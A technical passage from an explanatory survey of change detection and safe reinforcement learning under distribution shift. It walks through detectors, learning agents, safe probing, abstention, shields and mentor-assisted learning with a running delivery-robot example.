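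The right bet also depends on the kind of shift. If a worn range sensor reads too far as often as too near, high and low ranks both become more common, and a bet that ranks will mostly move one way gains nothing. In Kuang and Xia's tests, an earlier fixed-reference method almost never detected such symmetric shifts, but a bet on extreme ranks at both ends did detect them. They also proved that a small reference sample limits what any method that makes no assumptions about the distribution can detect. More new data can't fully compensate for a small reference sample.

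*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, October 2026) addressed a second weakness of the earlier fixed-reference method. That method protects against an unrepresentative reference by charging the bettor a small fee on every bet. During a long quiet period the fees reduce the bettor's money, which the bettor has to win back before raising an alarm. Unlike contamination, which is worst for early shifts, the fees are therefore worst for late ones. With a shift of one standard deviation in simulated data, the earlier method's median delay rose from 24 observations when the shift was immediate to 216 when it came after 4,000 normal observations.

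Liu and colleagues divide the initial money among bettors who start at different times. Each bettor keeps its share in cash until it starts, so one that starts just after the shift has paid no fees before then. They tested this on a stream of photographs that became corrupted partway through, for instance by noise or blur, using an image classifier's uncertainty as the signal. When the shift came after 8,000 clean photographs, and with a reference of 1,000, the new detector had a median delay of 51 photographs, compared with 245 for the older one.

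Dividing a single unit among the bettors limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, apart from the small chance that the reference sample is badly unrepresentative. An e-detector gives every new bettor a fresh unit, so it controls only the average run length. When the unit is divided, later bettors get smaller shares, so the delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the shift. Liu and colleagues proved that no detector that limits this probability can avoid this growth. For the robot, with a 5% limit, the formula log(t/α)/D gives a delay of about 1,100 crossings if the shift comes after one year and about 1,300 if it comes after ten. The extra delay seems modest for a guarantee that covers the robot's whole life.

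The speed guarantee covers a single lasting change to a new distribution, not gradual or recurring shifts, although the method also did well on simulated gradual shifts. The detector can only catch shifts that change the signal it monitors, and the robot's stated uncertainty might not change at all on the new road surface.

### Bets that a model learns

With text or images, it may be hard even to say what to rank. A broad measure of difference responds weakly to everything, and a narrow one misses whatever its designer didn't expect. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, also from October, let the bettor learn what has changed. At each step, the software

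1. uses the past data to guess when a change may have happened;
2. trains a classifier to tell the data before that point from the data after it;
3. applies the classifier to the next observation, and subtracts its average score on a calibration set of normal examples;
4. raises or lowers the bettor's money according to the difference.

Such flexibility would normally cause false alarms, because anyone who keeps searching for a pattern will eventually find one. To limit them, the software must fix each bet before the next observation arrives, and it must not use the calibration set to choose the bet. A pattern that exists only by chance in old data won't produce gains on new data. The guarantee is exact only as the calibration set grows without limit, but 30 examples were enough to control the average run length in the tests.

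One version of the bettor uses numerical summaries of the text or image, and another asks a language model to propose yes-or-no questions. When the share of restaurant reviews mentioning ambiance rose from 52% to 88%, the second version arrived at questions such as whether a review mentions the restaurant's atmosphere, and it was the fastest of the practical methods. A fixed detector that used sample texts about ambiance was slow even though it looked for ambiance from the start, evidently because its measure captured ambiance badly.

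Zhou and colleagues also tested the method on clinical notes that AI software had drafted at the University of California, San Francisco, before and after a known model update. All the learning detectors beat the fixed ones at the same average run length. This time the numerical summaries detected the change faster than the questions did, probably because the update had changed the whole structure of the notes. But the hospital's AI team found the questions more useful because they indicated, for example, that clinicians were now removing less redundant text. A person still has to interpret the questions, since they may point to something that accompanies the cause rather than the cause itself.

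### How slow drift escapes

A fixed reference can cause false alarms when conditions change harmlessly. If the operator's reference comes from summer, the alarm may go off every winter. Comparing this week with last week instead lets the reference adjust to the season, but the alarm may then miss danger that grows slowly, because each week looks much like the one before.

Suppose tire wear raises the robot's risk evenly from 0.1% to 1% over 300 days. The expected number of unsafe crossings starts at 7 a week and grows by about 1.5 each week. Chance typically changes the count from one week to the next by about 4 at the start and 12 at the end, so comparing each week with the previous one would almost never reveal the drift. Yet by day 300 the wear has caused about 1,350 extra unsafe crossings. Comparing each week with the original 7, which typically varies by only 2 or 3 by chance, would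 reveal the drift after about two months, when the expected count is close to 20.

Even with a fixed reference, the detector must be tuned to the right size of increase. The CUSUM tuned to a jump to 1% starts to climb steadily only when the risk passes 0.39%, around day 97, after about 140 extra unsafe crossings. Adding a component tuned to a smaller rise would trigger the alarm earlier.

Detection also depends on how much time the comparison spans. According to *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, short windows suit sudden shifts but may miss gradual ones, while long windows can miss rapid ones. *Q-TRACE* (2026), which concerns attacks on quantum-encrypted communication, uses two sets of detectors. The first compares recent data with the 48 windows just before, so slow, harmless drift nearly cancels out, but an attacker who increases the interference slowly enough can escape detection.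 The second compares recent data with measurements from when the equipment was commissioned. It will eventually catch the attacker, but it needs a higher threshold because harmless drift accumulates in its comparisons.

References can also move because the measuring instrument has changed. Suppose software labels the robot's crossing videos, and the supplier updates that software. A rise in "unsafe" labels could then come from changes on the road or from the update. *Who Drifted* (2026) describes this problem for language models that grade other models' answers, and proposes regularly having the current grader score a fixed set of examples that people have already labeled. Since the examples never change, any change in their scores must come from the grader. The robot's operator could do the same with a few hundred old videos.

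### The cost of testing every day

Many monitoring systems use neither CUSUM nor betting. They run an ordinary statistical test each day, usually at the 5% level, on every input the model receives. With 14 independent inputs and no shift at all, the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 51%

a day. The average run length is about two days. Real inputs are usually correlated, which tends to lower the figure, but even a single test at 5% gives a false alarm every 20 days on average.

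The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. At 0.05/14, or about 0.0036 per test, the chance of a false alarm falls to just under 5% a day. This corrects for running 14 tests but not for repeating them every day. To get one false alarm per 1,000 days, the operator would have to run each test at about 0.00007. At that level, a day's data would rarely be enough to detect anything but a large shift. A detector that accumulates evidence from day to day avoids this problem.

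Singh counted false alarms from the population stability index on income records with 14 inputs. With ten bins and the common alarm threshold of 0.2, the index raised false alarms on an average of 29 days out of 30 with 100 records a day, 12.2 days with 150, and none with 300 or more. False alarms fall as the number of records grows because chance alone gives the index an average of about 9/n for n records, if there are ten bins and a large reference. For 50 records, that is already 0.18. A fixed threshold of 0.2 is therefore much more likely to raise a false alarm at a small shop than at a large bank.

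Singh's other results are weaker evidence about repeated testing. The three statistical tests ran at the 5% level. At that level, one test a day should give about 1.5 false alarms in 30 days, and 14 independent tests a day should give a false alarm on about 15 of those days. Singh reports at most 0.6 false alarms and doesn't explain the gap, so the low figures are no reason to think that daily testing is safe. The correction for multiple tests is also doubtful. The paper gives 0.05/14 as about 0.007, twice the true value, and the correction may never have taken effect, since the false-alarm counts with and without it are identical at every batch size.

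E-detectors are a neater way to watch many signals at once. The operator can run one for each of the 14 inputs and raise an alarm when their average reaches a million. The average run length is then at least a million crossings, even if the inputs are strongly correlated. If only one input responds to a shift, the other 13 dilute its evidence by a factor of at most 14. For a signal as informative as the count of unsafe crossings, that delays the alarm by log(14)/0.0141, or about 190 crossings.

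## Detecting change while an agent learns and acts

A learning robot influences its own data, unlike a detector that monitors 14 fixed inputs. Where the robot drives and how it brakes determine which changes can appear in its records, and these choices keep changing as it learns.

Suppose the robot can reach its customers by Mill Street or Canal Street. So far, 0.1% of its crossings on Mill Street and 0.5% of those on Canal Street have been unsafe, so it has learned to make 99% of its 1,000 daily crossings on Mill Street. If the risk on Canal Street then rises to 5%, a CUSUM with an average run length of a million needs about 190 crossings there to detect the change, which takes 19 days at ten crossings a day. If the city instead installs a traffic light and the risk falls to 0.01%, detection takes about 3,100 crossings, or ten months. A robot that has stopped using Canal Street cannot detect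 either change.

Both blind spots matter for safety. A robot that fails to notice the traffic light still has about one unsafe crossing a day when it could have one every ten days. The rise in risk on Canal Street does no harm while the robot avoids that street, but if roadworks close Mill Street, all 1,000 crossings move to Canal Street. Based on its records, the robot would then expect five unsafe crossings a day, when the true number is fifty.

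Learning also distorts the overall figures. When the robot still divided its crossings equally between the two streets, 0.3% of them were unsafe. If heavier traffic doubled the risk on both streets while the robot was learning to prefer Mill Street, the overall rate would still fall, to about 0.21%. Conversely, if the robot learns to brake more gently, its braking data change even though the road has not, and a detector that compares this month with last month may raise a false alarm.

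### Testing learned models against each other

One remedy is to compare only what follows the same action in the same situation. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2021), in *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning via Online High-Confidence Change-Point Detection*, built an early system of this kind, called MBCD. It keeps a library of models, one for each regime encountered so far. Each model consists of five neural networks that predict the next state and reward from the current state and action, and estimate how uncertain the prediction is. After every step, the software

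1. updates a CUSUM total for each stored model k, Wₖ ← max(0, Wₖ + log(pₖ/p_current)), where p is the probability that a model gave to what actually happened;
2. updates one more total for "none of these", which rises when the current model's predictions typically miss by more than a set number of standard deviations (two in the main test);
3. switches to another model and its policy if that model's total passes a threshold, or creates a new model if the "none of these" total does.

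A new regime starts with a copy of the previous policy.

The main test used a simulated two-legged runner in which a joint could fail, a headwind could start, or the target speed could change. The totals crossed the threshold of 100 within a few steps of a change. If the models were exact, that threshold would give an average of at least 10⁴³ steps between false alarms. But the agent learns the models from limited data, so they are inexact, and a new policy can lead it to states where the current model predicts badly.

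If the software monitored only the delivery robot's unsafe crossings, a threshold of 100 would be far too high, because detecting a change would take about 7,100 crossings, or a week. Braking data are much more informative. Suppose the current model predicts that the robot slows at 5.9 m/s² in a hard stop, give or take 0.5, while a model saved from last winter predicts 2.9. If the new surface has the grip of a frosty road, each hard stop adds about 18 to the winter model's total, and the software switches to that model after six stops. A gentle stop at 2 m/s² adds nothing, because both models predict it equally well. A robot that has learned to drive smoothly may therefore have no evidence that its grip has halved until it has to stop suddenly.

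In each new regime, MBCD begins testing for changes only after a warm-up period, when its five networks mostly agree. Alegre and colleagues argue that some assumption about how long regimes last is necessary, because every method fails if regimes can change arbitrarily fast. MBCD also treated the headwind as part of the normal regime, since the wind barely changed how the runner moved and ignoring it reduced reward only slightly. A difference that small might still matter for safety when a robot is near traffic. Detecting a new regime doesn't tell the agent how to behave in it, and the runner's reward dropped in new regimes and recovered only as it learned.

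### When the policy is part of the evidence

*Statistical Context Detection for Deep Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Dick, Nath and colleagues, 2024) introduces SWOKS, a method that detects changes without learning a model of the world. SWOKS collects batches of experience in which each data point contains an action, a reward and the network's internal summary of what the agent observed. It compares the latest batch with an older one using the sliced Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the effort needed to move one cloud of points onto the other. It then uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, to check whether these distances have recently grown.

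Because the test runs repeatedly, Dick and colleagues set its significance level at 0.001 and multiply the older distances by 1.1 before comparing. They chose this correction in preliminary trials, and its exact false-alarm rate is unknown. When they used a factor of 1.4 instead, the software misidentified three other tasks as the first one.

Learning itself changes the data, so SWOKS runs no tests for 50,000 steps after each change it detects. If each of the robot's crossings counted as one step, a second shift could go undetected for 50 days. When detection is late, the old policy has already trained on data from the new regime, as happens with EWC when the boundary signal is late. SWOKS therefore saves the policy every 50 training iterations and, when it detects a change, stores the last saved copy as the policy for the old task.

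Recognizing that an old regime has returned is harder, because the data from that regime depended on the policy the agent was using. To make a fair comparison, SWOKS has to rerun its old policies one after another. Dick and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable when the regimes look alike. For example, if a reward may be in any of four corners and the agent can't see which, it has to try the corners. The delivery robot would have to try its summer braking on a road that may be icy to find out whether summer conditions have returned.

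SWOKS learned all four tasks in a test where the tasks differed only in their rewards. The task-free method of Aljundi and colleagues, which uses a single network, could not maintain performance on all of them. In a grid world, SWOKS recognized a third task as new, but the agent failed to learn it.

### Errors that persist from one step to the next

MBCD adds up evidence over time, but it scores each prediction separately. A fault can leave every reading as plausible as before and change only how the errors are correlated over time. Suppose the robot's range sensor is typically off by 1 meter and the software averages 25 readings. If the errors are independent, the average is typically off by 0.2 meters. If dirt on the lens gives each error a correlation of 0.95 with the one before, but leaves the typical error at 1 meter, the average is typically off by about 0.8 meters.

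Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, tested this kind of fault by changing the correlation of the noise in simulated worlds but not its size. They compared PEDM, a leading detector based on one-step predictions, with their own method, DEXTER. DEXTER computes features of the last ten steps, such as the number of peaks and the correlation between successive values, and scores how easily random splits separate these features from normal data. In the simplest test, DEXTER ranked an abnormal step as more unusual than a normal one 89% of the time, while PEDM did so 51% of the time, about the same as guessing.

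Nasvytis and colleagues then fed the scores of both methods into a CUSUM. The table shows the average number of steps until an alarm. A figure of about 200 means the episode ended without an alarm.

| Change | PEDM with CUSUM | DEXTER with CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated noise alone | 200 | 20 |
| Balancing a pole, correlated sensor noise | 133 | 13 |
| Robot arm, correlated sensor noise | 19 | 20 |
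| Balancing a pole, slightly altered motor strength | 153 | 45 |
| Balancing a pole, severely altered motor strength | 1.7 | 50 |

The first row shows that accumulating scores does not help if each score contains almost no evidence. DEXTER is much slower on severe faults, so a robot would do best to run both. The tests were all simulated and did not include noise correlated across sensors.

### Probing on a schedule

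Better statistics cannot reveal a change on Canal Street if the robot never goes there. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026), in *DARLING*, solve this by making the agent look everywhere from time to time. DARLING wraps around any learning algorithm designed for a world that doesn't change, and works as follows:

1. In most episodes, the learning algorithm acts and learns as usual.
2. At regular intervals there is a probing episode, in which the agent chooses all its actions uniformly at random. The learning algorithm never receives this data.
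3. For each combination of state, action and step in the episode, the software keeps a history of the rewards from probing. For each possible next state, it also keeps a history of ones and zeros that records whether the agent went there.
4. A change detector tests each history whenever it grows. The experiments used a generalized likelihood ratio test, which considers every possible change point and checks whether two averages fit the data much better than one.
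5. After an alarm, DARLING resets the learning algorithm and erases all the histories.

The probing policy never changes, so the agent's learning cannot distort the evidence. Testing each history separately also prevents the confusion caused by averaging over two streets. For a delivery run of ten decisions, with ten possible places and four possible actions, DARLING keeps 400 reward histories and 4,000 histories of next states.

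The theory measures success by dynamic regret, the total reward lost compared with an agent that always uses the best policy for the current regime. With S states, A actions, H steps per episode, T episodes and N sudden changes, DARLING's regret grows no faster than

√(S · A · H³ · N · T),

apart from logarithmic factors. Four times as many changes double this bound. If changes keep arriving at a constant rate, N grows with T, so the bound allows a constant average loss per episode for as long as the agent operates.

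Gerogiannis and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do fundamentally better. Their proof is a more elaborate version of the two-street problem. In one world, one choice is slightly better than all others. A second world is identical except that the choice the algorithm tries least is better still. An algorithm that rarely tries this choice can hardly tell the two worlds apart, so it must lose reward in at least one of them. The proof repeats this construction after every change.

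DARLING's bound assumes that, at every step of a probing episode, random actions lead to each state with at least some fixed probability p. It also assumes that changes are far enough apart for the histories to fill up. Collecting n samples for one combination takes roughly A · n/(p · α) episodes, where α is the share of episodes used for probing.

The separation assumption is very demanding. The theorem sets α to √(SAH)/(2√T · (log T)²) until the first restart. For the robot's delivery runs and T = 50,000, this gives one probing run in about 2,600. At 100 runs a day, the robot would probe every 26 days, or about 20 times in total. That would yield 200 samples for 400 combinations, far too few to detect a change. Even if T were a billion, the average combination would get only about 18 samples.

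In experiments on ten benchmarks, DARLING earned more reward than all its competitors, even with an average of up to 659 changes in 50,000 episodes. Gerogiannis and colleagues acknowledge that almost all of these experiments violated the assumptions. They set the probing rate by the same formula, and in a world the size of the robot's, about 34 changes would occur between consecutive probing episodes. The high rewards may therefore be due more to the underlying learning algorithm than to prompt detection.

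### What went wrong with MASTER

MASTER, which Chen-Yu Wei and Haipeng Luo introduced in 2021, had seemed to solve the same problem without advance knowledge of the changes. It tests for changes indirectly, by checking whether the agent has lost more reward than its learning algorithm could lose in an unchanging world. Gerogiannis and colleagues calculated that this test cannot raise an alarm in fewer than 1.4 × 10¹⁹ episodes, even in worlds with few states. An agent that completed a thousand episodes a second would need about 460 million years to run that many. The simplest settings in their experiments would require about 7.7 × 10²⁰ episodes.

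Gerogiannis and colleagues also found an error in the proof of MASTER's regret bound. MASTER runs several copies of its learning algorithm and uses random draws, made in advance, to decide when each one starts. One step of the proof covers only cases in which the current block of episodes is still running. But an alarm can end a block early, and whether it does depends on which copies have started. Restricting the proof to these cases therefore changes the probabilities of the draws, but the proof uses the original probabilities and treats the draws as independent. Gerogiannis and colleagues doubt that the error is easy to fix. The bound could still be true, but it needs a new proof.

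### Why low regret is not safety

Regret measures lost reward, and serious harm may reduce reward only slightly. Suppose the robot earns 1 for each safe crossing and 0 for each unsafe one. After resurfacing, its average reward falls from 0.999 to 0.990, a loss of less than 1%. A robot that stays at the curb nine more times per 1,000 attempts loses just as much reward without endangering anyone, so a regret bound does not distinguish the two cases.

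Designers can raise the penalty for an unsafe crossing or set a separate limit on safety costs. *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (Ding and Lavaei, 2022) gave the first performance guarantees for learning under such a limit when rewards, transitions and safety costs all change. Its algorithm restarts its estimates at regular intervals and must be given the total amount of change in advance. It limits violations only in the long run, so safe episodes can offset dangerous ones, as with the robot's yearly limit. Ding and Lavaei consider it difficult or impossible to guarantee few or no violations without knowing how the process will change.

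*Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs* (2023) removes the need to know the total change in advance. In return, the bound on total violation over K episodes, in which safe episodes still offset dangerous ones, grows with K^(7/8), or with K^(3/4) in an improved version. To reduce the bound on average violation tenfold, the agent needs 100 million times as many episodes with the first version and 10,000 times as many with the second.

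Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints*, do not allow this offsetting, because avoiding one collision does not undo an earlier crash. They bound both regret and violations by roughly √T + C, where C measures how far the rewards and costs stray from the best-fitting constant values. For a brief disturbance, C is small. If the robot's risk is ten times the normal level for ten days, C is 90. But if the surface changes halfway through the year and stays that way, C is about 1,640, which is also the number of extra unsafe crossings if nobody responds for six months. (The transitions are constant in this model, so the danger has to be part of the cost of crossing.)

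For lasting shifts, then, the bound guarantees little more than doing nothing would achieve. A 2009 impossibility result by Mannor and colleagues explains why a much better bound is impossible. If costs can change arbitrarily, no algorithm can always make both its average regret and its average violation shrink toward zero when regret is measured against the best fixed policy that meets the limits on average.

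### Probing without causing harm

An agent that keeps its total violations within a budget may still take a dangerous action at any step. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) therefore treats the safety of each action as a separate requirement, which random probing can violate.

A robot that probes for change by choosing uniformly among all actions at a road crossing is as likely to drive out in front of a car as to wait for it. Suppose the robot makes 1,000 crossings a day, one of which is normally unsafe. If one crossing in 100 is a probe and one probe in ten is unsafe, probing adds one unsafe crossing a day, which doubles the normal rate. Over a year it adds 365, about as many as a tenfold rise in risk would add in 40 days. If there is one such shift a year, probing does more harm than good unless it shortens the detection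 delay by more than about 40 days.

DARLING's reachability assumption makes the conflict worse. It requires random actions to lead to every state with some minimum probability, and the robot's states include standing in the lane while a car approaches. If the operator forbids the actions that lead there, that probability is zero and the guarantee no longer applies. The version of DARLING for very large state spaces also runs a block of random episodes after every restart, so the agent would act at random just when conditions had changed. By its formula, the block would last thousands of episodes even in a small world.

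Steinparz, Schmied and colleagues (2022), in *Reactive Exploration to Cope With Non-Stationarity in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, instead have the agent explore in response to the shifts it encounters. This may reduce unnecessary exploration when the environment is stable, but it also concentrates exploration in the periods when the agent knows least about the consequences.

A safer approach is to probe only with actions that have a good safety record. The operator could schedule a few crossings of Canal Street each day at quiet hours, or have the robot make six hard stops each morning on an empty stretch of the new surface. With the braking models described above, those six stops would reveal the loss of grip before the first delivery.

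Such probes miss some changes. Hard stops on one street provide no evidence about the surface of another, and crossings at quiet hours do not reveal that rush-hour drivers have started to speed. The robot also learns nothing about the actions it is not allowed to try. It remains too cautious if one of them has become safe, and if an emergency maneuver has stopped working, the operator may find out only in an emergency. Tests on a closed track or in simulation can detect some of these changes if they reproduce the new conditions.

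The record of which actions are safe also comes from before the shift, so it can become as outdated as the robot's 30-meter rule. The hard stops in the robot's morning test are harmless on an empty bike path, but they could cause a collision once the city opens the path to fast electric bikes.

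## Acting cautiously while the situation is uncertain

While evidence of a shift builds up, the robot still has to decide 1,000 times a day whether to cross. A system with uncertainty-triggered caution abstains, slows down, restricts its actions or asks for help when its uncertainty passes a threshold. This caution can take effect within a single crossing, before anyone knows what has changed. But it works only if the uncertainty estimate rises when the regime changes, and the common estimates often don't.

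### How systems estimate their uncertainty

An ensemble is a group of networks, often five, that developers train on the same task from different random starting points. The networks tend to agree where they had plenty of training examples and to disagree elsewhere. If network m predicts an unsafe crossing with probability pₘ, and p̄ is the average prediction, the total uncertainty splits into two parts:

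p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pₘ(1 − pₘ) + variance of pₘ.

The first part is the randomness the networks predict in the outcome itself, and the second is their disagreement. Suppose a car is 30 to 60 meters away, and the five networks put the risk at 0.4%, 0.5%, 0.5%, 0.5% and 0.6%. These estimates differ little, and on the old surface they are accurate. On the new surface the true risk is 5%, but the readings at the curb are the same, so the networks produce the same five numbers.

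Tests of ensembles give mixed results even when the inputs do change. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments in which uncertainty methods that looked reasonable on familiar data failed badly after a shift, although ensembles were among the most robust. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026), an ensemble of five networks did little better than a single network, both on familiar data and after a shift. Results were better in *Quantum parameter estimation with uncertainty quantification from continuous measurement data* (2025), where an ensemble analyzed the time delays between signals from a quantum system. As the system's oscillation frequency moved away from its training value, the delays changed and the ensemble's uncertainty almost always rose.

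Conformal prediction uses past errors to produce a range or a set of answers. Suppose the robot has records of 999 stops. The software sorts the errors in its predicted braking distances from smallest to largest and takes the 950th, which is 0.1 meters. It then adds 0.1 meters on either side of each new prediction. This range contains the true distance at least 95% of the time, provided the new stop is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of the stops is equally likely. Resurfacing breaks that condition. The robot still predicts 1.0 meters but now needs 2.0 to stop, so the range is as narrow as before and almost never contains the true distance.

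A third approach measures how far an input is from the training data, for example by its distance from the most similar training example. The result depends heavily on whether the software compares camera images or the network's internal representations of them. A network that learned to ignore the shade of the asphalt may represent old and new roads almost identically, even if the images differ.

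A concept shift can leave all three estimates unchanged, just as it can leave the input monitors unchanged. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) gives constructed examples in which outcomes become inherently harder to predict for some inputs after a shift. It proposes a separate audit model, which may signal this uncertainty better than retraining the original model would. A simpler improvement for the robot is to add the deceleration measured in recent stops to the inputs. The loss of grip then produces an unfamiliar input, at least after the robot has braked hard.

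### Abstaining

COMPOSER, a model that predicts sepsis, can decline to give a risk score. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*, tested it on records of 515,720 patients from intensive care units and emergency departments at two academic medical centers. Every hour, the software

1. condenses the patient's vital signs, laboratory results and other data into a short list of numbers, giving less weight to old measurements;
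2. compares this list with two "trust sets" of training examples, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without it;
3. calculates, for each set, the share of examples that are at least as atypical as the new patient;
4. gives a risk score if either share is above 5%, and otherwise labels the case indeterminate.

If only 30 of 1,000 examples in each set are as atypical as the new patient, both shares are 3% and COMPOSER abstains.

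COMPOSER abstained in about 20% of the hourly checks on patients without sepsis and 8% of those on patients with it. In the second hospital's intensive care units, it raised 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, compared with 0.296 for an ordinary neural network. In a 20-bed unit, that is fewer than one false alarm an hour instead of about six. Abstention may not explain the whole difference, since the two models also handled old measurements differently. In the median cohort, COMPOSER abstained throughout the period before sepsis for only 1.1% of patients with sepsis.

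The study's records end in February 2020, just before the pandemic caused the surge in alerts from Epic's model. COMPOSER might have abstained on many COVID-19 patients because their combination of measurements was new. But if a patient's measurements resembled those of earlier sepsis patients, COMPOSER would have given a score, even if those measurements no longer indicated sepsis.

Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious what clinicians should do with an indeterminate case. They suggest separating cases with missing data, where another laboratory test might help, from other unusual cases. They also propose using the weekly or monthly share of indeterminate cases as a trigger for updating the model. Two emergency departments later began using COMPOSER, and *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* reports an associated 17% relative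 reduction in hospital deaths from sepsis. The system described in that paper also uses a language model to check for alternative diagnoses when COMPOSER's score falls in a range where it is unreliable.

Abstaining is comparatively safe in a hospital because doctors and nurses keep caring for the patient. The delivery robot can decline to start crossing, but once it is in the lane, doing nothing is often the worst action it can take.

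### Restricting actions

A shield is software that checks each action before the system carries it out. If the learned policy proposes an action that looks too risky, the shield replaces it with a safer one. The obvious way to make the system more cautious is to lower the risk that the shield permits.

Tomashevskiy's adjustment-speed method lowers it when conditions seem likely to change faster than the agent can adapt. A network condenses recent experience into a list of numbers, κ, that describes the current regime. A second network forecasts κ ten updates ahead. The size of the expected change is the distance

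A = ‖forecast κ − current κ‖.

The method compares this with the agent's capacity to adapt, C. To set C, the developer collects the shifts in training after which the agent's violation rate stayed below a chosen level over the following 1,000 steps, and takes a high quantile of their sizes. The feasibility ratio is ρ = A/C, with a tiny constant added to C to avoid division by zero. If ρ exceeds 1, the shield lowers the permitted risk from its normal value τ₀ to

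τ = τ₀ − λ(ρ − 1),

where λ sets the strength of the response. The shield lets the proposed action through if its estimated risk is at most τ. Otherwise it chooses the least risky permitted action, or a conservative fallback if it can permit none.

Suppose κ is the road's friction coefficient, and the robot has recovered safely from drops of up to 0.1. The software forecasts that frost will reduce friction from 0.6 to 0.4 tonight, so A is 0.2 and ρ is 2. If τ₀ is 0.2% and λ is 0.1%, the permitted risk falls to 0.1%.

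The software has no data from which to forecast the overnight paving. Before the work, it predicts no change, so A is close to zero and the shield stays at its normal setting. Once κ has caught up with the new surface, the software again predicts no further change, and A returns to zero even if the robot still brakes as it did before. The method therefore suits gradual or recurring shifts better than sudden ones. Another weakness is that the calibration of C counts only the shifts from which the agent recovered. If the agent recovers from one large shift in ten, that success can raise C, but the nine failures don't lower it.

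Tomashevskiy tested the method on a simulated car merging onto a highway, where traffic density, the speed and aggressiveness of other drivers, and sensor noise changed between regimes. Each agent trained for 20,000 steps, with ten random seeds. One variant used only the shield, another used only a penalty subtracted from the reward when ρ exceeded 1, and the full method used both. The table shows the share of steps with a violation. The early window covers the first 1,000 steps after a regime change, and the late window covers steps 3,000 to 5,000.

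| Method | Early window | Late window | Highest in any 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 0.0690 | 0.0698 | 0.0840 |
| Penalty only | 0.0560 | 0.0598 | 0.0415 |
| Shield only | 0.0510 | 0.0308 | 0.0335 |
| Both | 0.0440 | 0.0402 | 0.0535 |

The full method reduced early violations by 36%, but the test does not isolate a transition. The regime had only a 0.5 probability of staying the same at each step, so regimes lasted two steps on average. An "early" window of 1,000 steps thus contained about 500 further changes, as did any other stretch of that length. This explains why the agent without a safety mechanism had almost the same violation rate early (0.0690) and late (0.0698). If each change had caused a period of danger followed by recovery, the early rate should have been clearly higher. Even in the slowest setting that Tomashevskiy tried, regimes lasted 100 steps on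 average, so each early window still contained about ten of them. The two-step regimes also give the forecasting network little useful information, because the current regime is almost no guide to the one ten steps later.

Some of the figures also contradict each other. The early rate is an average over windows of 1,000 steps, so it cannot be higher than the highest rate in any 1,000 steps, yet it is higher in the penalty-only and shield-only rows. The experiment offers some evidence that the safety mechanisms reduce violations in constantly changing traffic, but not that they protect an agent while it recovers from a shift. It also lacks a full analysis of task performance, so it is unclear how much the mechanisms reduced that performance.

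The adjustment-speed rule is part of LILAC+, a framework presented in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*. LILAC+ has two more rules. One adapts limits such as the minimum gap between cars to current and forecast traffic. The other converts a long-run safety budget into a limit for the next action, in the simplest version by dividing the remaining budget by the remaining number of actions. Suppose the robot may make 730 unsafe crossings in a year of 365,000, and has made 600 after 180 days. The remaining 130 have to last for 185,000 crossings, so the permitted risk per crossing falls from 0.2% to 0.07%. This adjustment makes it harder for a yearly average to mask a dangerous month.

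In the same highway simulation, an agent without safety limits averaged 165.1 violations, compared with 4.8 for an agent with fixed limits and 1.6 for LILAC+. Fixed limits thus achieved about 98% of LILAC+'s reduction. Rewards fell from 177.6 without limits to 119.5 with fixed limits and 109.7 with LILAC+. The software read the traffic conditions directly from the simulator, so every shift was in effect announced.

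A lower limit also helps less than it seems to if the risk estimates are wrong. The robot underestimates its risk by a factor of ten on its new surface. If the shield lowers the permitted risk from 0.2% to 0.1%, it still permits a crossing with an estimated risk of 0.08% and a true risk of 0.8%. A physical margin, such as a lower speed, relies less on the estimate.

### Asking for help

An agent that asks a person can find out which action is safe without trying it. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) shows when an agent can do this and still need less and less help. In each round, the agent observes an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who demonstrates the right action. The payoff of a round is the probability of avoiding an irreparable accident in it. The agent tries to maximize the product of all payoffs, because small risks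 accumulate. If each of the robot's crossings had a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal accident, the robot would have only a 69% chance of getting through a year of 365,000 crossings without one.

The agent never observes the payoffs, so it learns only from the mentor. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own.

Plaut and colleagues first proved that an agent cannot, in general, reliably avoid catastrophe if the share of rounds in which it asks its mentor for help shrinks toward zero. Suppose the possible inputs fall into many sections, and the right action in one section provides no information about the others. There can be so many sections that the agent never asks about most of them and has to guess. Each wrong guess adds only a little risk, but over a long enough time the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would.

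Their positive result needs further assumptions. The mentor's policy must be fixed, and it must belong to a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn in an ordinary setting without catastrophes. For some such classes, the inputs must also not be concentrated too precisely on the hardest cases. The last assumption, local generalization, requires that what the mentor would do in a similar situation x′ is nearly as good in the current situation x:

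|payoff of the mentor's action for x − payoff of the mentor's action for x′| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

Under these assumptions, the following algorithm works:

1. In a random share p of rounds, ask the mentor and reduce the weight of every candidate policy that disagrees with the answer.
2. In all other rounds, pick a candidate policy at random, favoring those with more weight, and see which action it recommends.
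3. Ask for help if the input is far from every stored input for which the mentor chose that action, and store the answer. Otherwise take the action.

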